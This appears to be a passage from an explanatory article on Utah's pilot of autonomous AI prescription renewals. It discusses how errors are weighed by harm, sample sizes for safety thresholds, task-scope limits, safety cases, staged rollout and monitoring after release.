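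The harm an error could do matters more than how much reasoning the task takes. According to Mesko, the acne pilot uses a fixed list of creams and other topical treatments, and no oral drugs. Choosing one for a new patient takes more reasoning than many renewals, because the system must first recognise acne. But most mistakes would cause irritation or a few wasted weeks, and the patient would usually notice and stop. Renewing the blood thinner apixaban may take fewer steps, but a wrong renewal could lead to a fatal bleed. Wrongly refusing it could lead to a stroke, so passing the case to a doctor is safe only if the doctor answers quickly.

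A better threshold would be the rate of serious harm, compared with the care the same patients would otherwise receive, and calculated separately for those at highest risk. Utah's phases include too few patients to meet a strict version of this. Showing that fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong takes about 3,000 renewals in a row without such an error. Phases 1 and 2 cover 1,250 patients, an average of six or seven for each drug on the list. If each patient had one renewal and there were no serious errors, the results could rule out an overall rate above about 2.4 in 1,000, but they would provide very little information about any one drug.

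### Ways to remove supervision gradually

**Limits by task** are the simplest option. Mesko favours them, as do Liu and Liu, who propose an "automation scope of practice", a record of what a system may do and under what conditions, much like the limits on a nurse's or pharmacist's role. Utah's memo shows how detailed these conditions can be. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs, and the state's slides report that one drug has since been removed. For three drugs that prevent clots, the memo proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and twice-yearly reviews after that. A doctor would no longer approve each renewal but would still see the patient regularly.

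A **safety case** is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways. Liu and Liu suggest writing one for each kind of autonomous action, using evidence from the place where the system will work and stating the remaining risks. A safety case for prescription renewals might have to show how the system would detect a pregnancy that isn't in the dispensing record. Missing evidence is easier to see in a safety case than in a list of benchmarks. One weakness is that the company usually writes the safety case, so someone independent has to check it for gaps. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their framework doesn't itself establish that delegated action is safe.

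Removing review in stages, as in Utah, limits the number of patients at risk while evidence is collected. The stages would work better if they depended on results instead of patient numbers, and if each group of drugs moved forward separately. Allergy tablets could then reach phase 3 while blood thinners stayed in phase 1. This approach fits well with Jia and colleagues' proposal to delegate only cases that meet set criteria.

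**Monitoring after release** is necessary but can't replace the earlier checks. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten are seriously wrong. A random review of 5% to 10% would find at most one of them on average. Reviewing more of the risky renewals and fewer of the routine ones would find more errors for the same amount of work, and links to hospital records could reveal harm that patients never report. Utah also needs to decide beforehand which results would stop the service. Liu and Liu recommend suspending or downgrading a system's permissions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify what error rate would lead it to do so.

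These measures work best together because each deals with mistakes in a different way. Task limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, introducing the system in stages reduces the number of patients exposed to it, and monitoring can find errors too rare to appear in a trial. The state is considering similar longer-term approaches, including a "digital residency" in which an AI system would work under observation before getting a licence, as new doctors do.

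Mesko expects narrow uses to become more common in the coming years but thinks broad autonomous prescribing may be a decade away. Models are improving fast enough that they may be capable of it sooner. But most of Mesko's conditions, including a defined scope, studies in patients and clear liability, depend as much on regulators and researchers as on the models.
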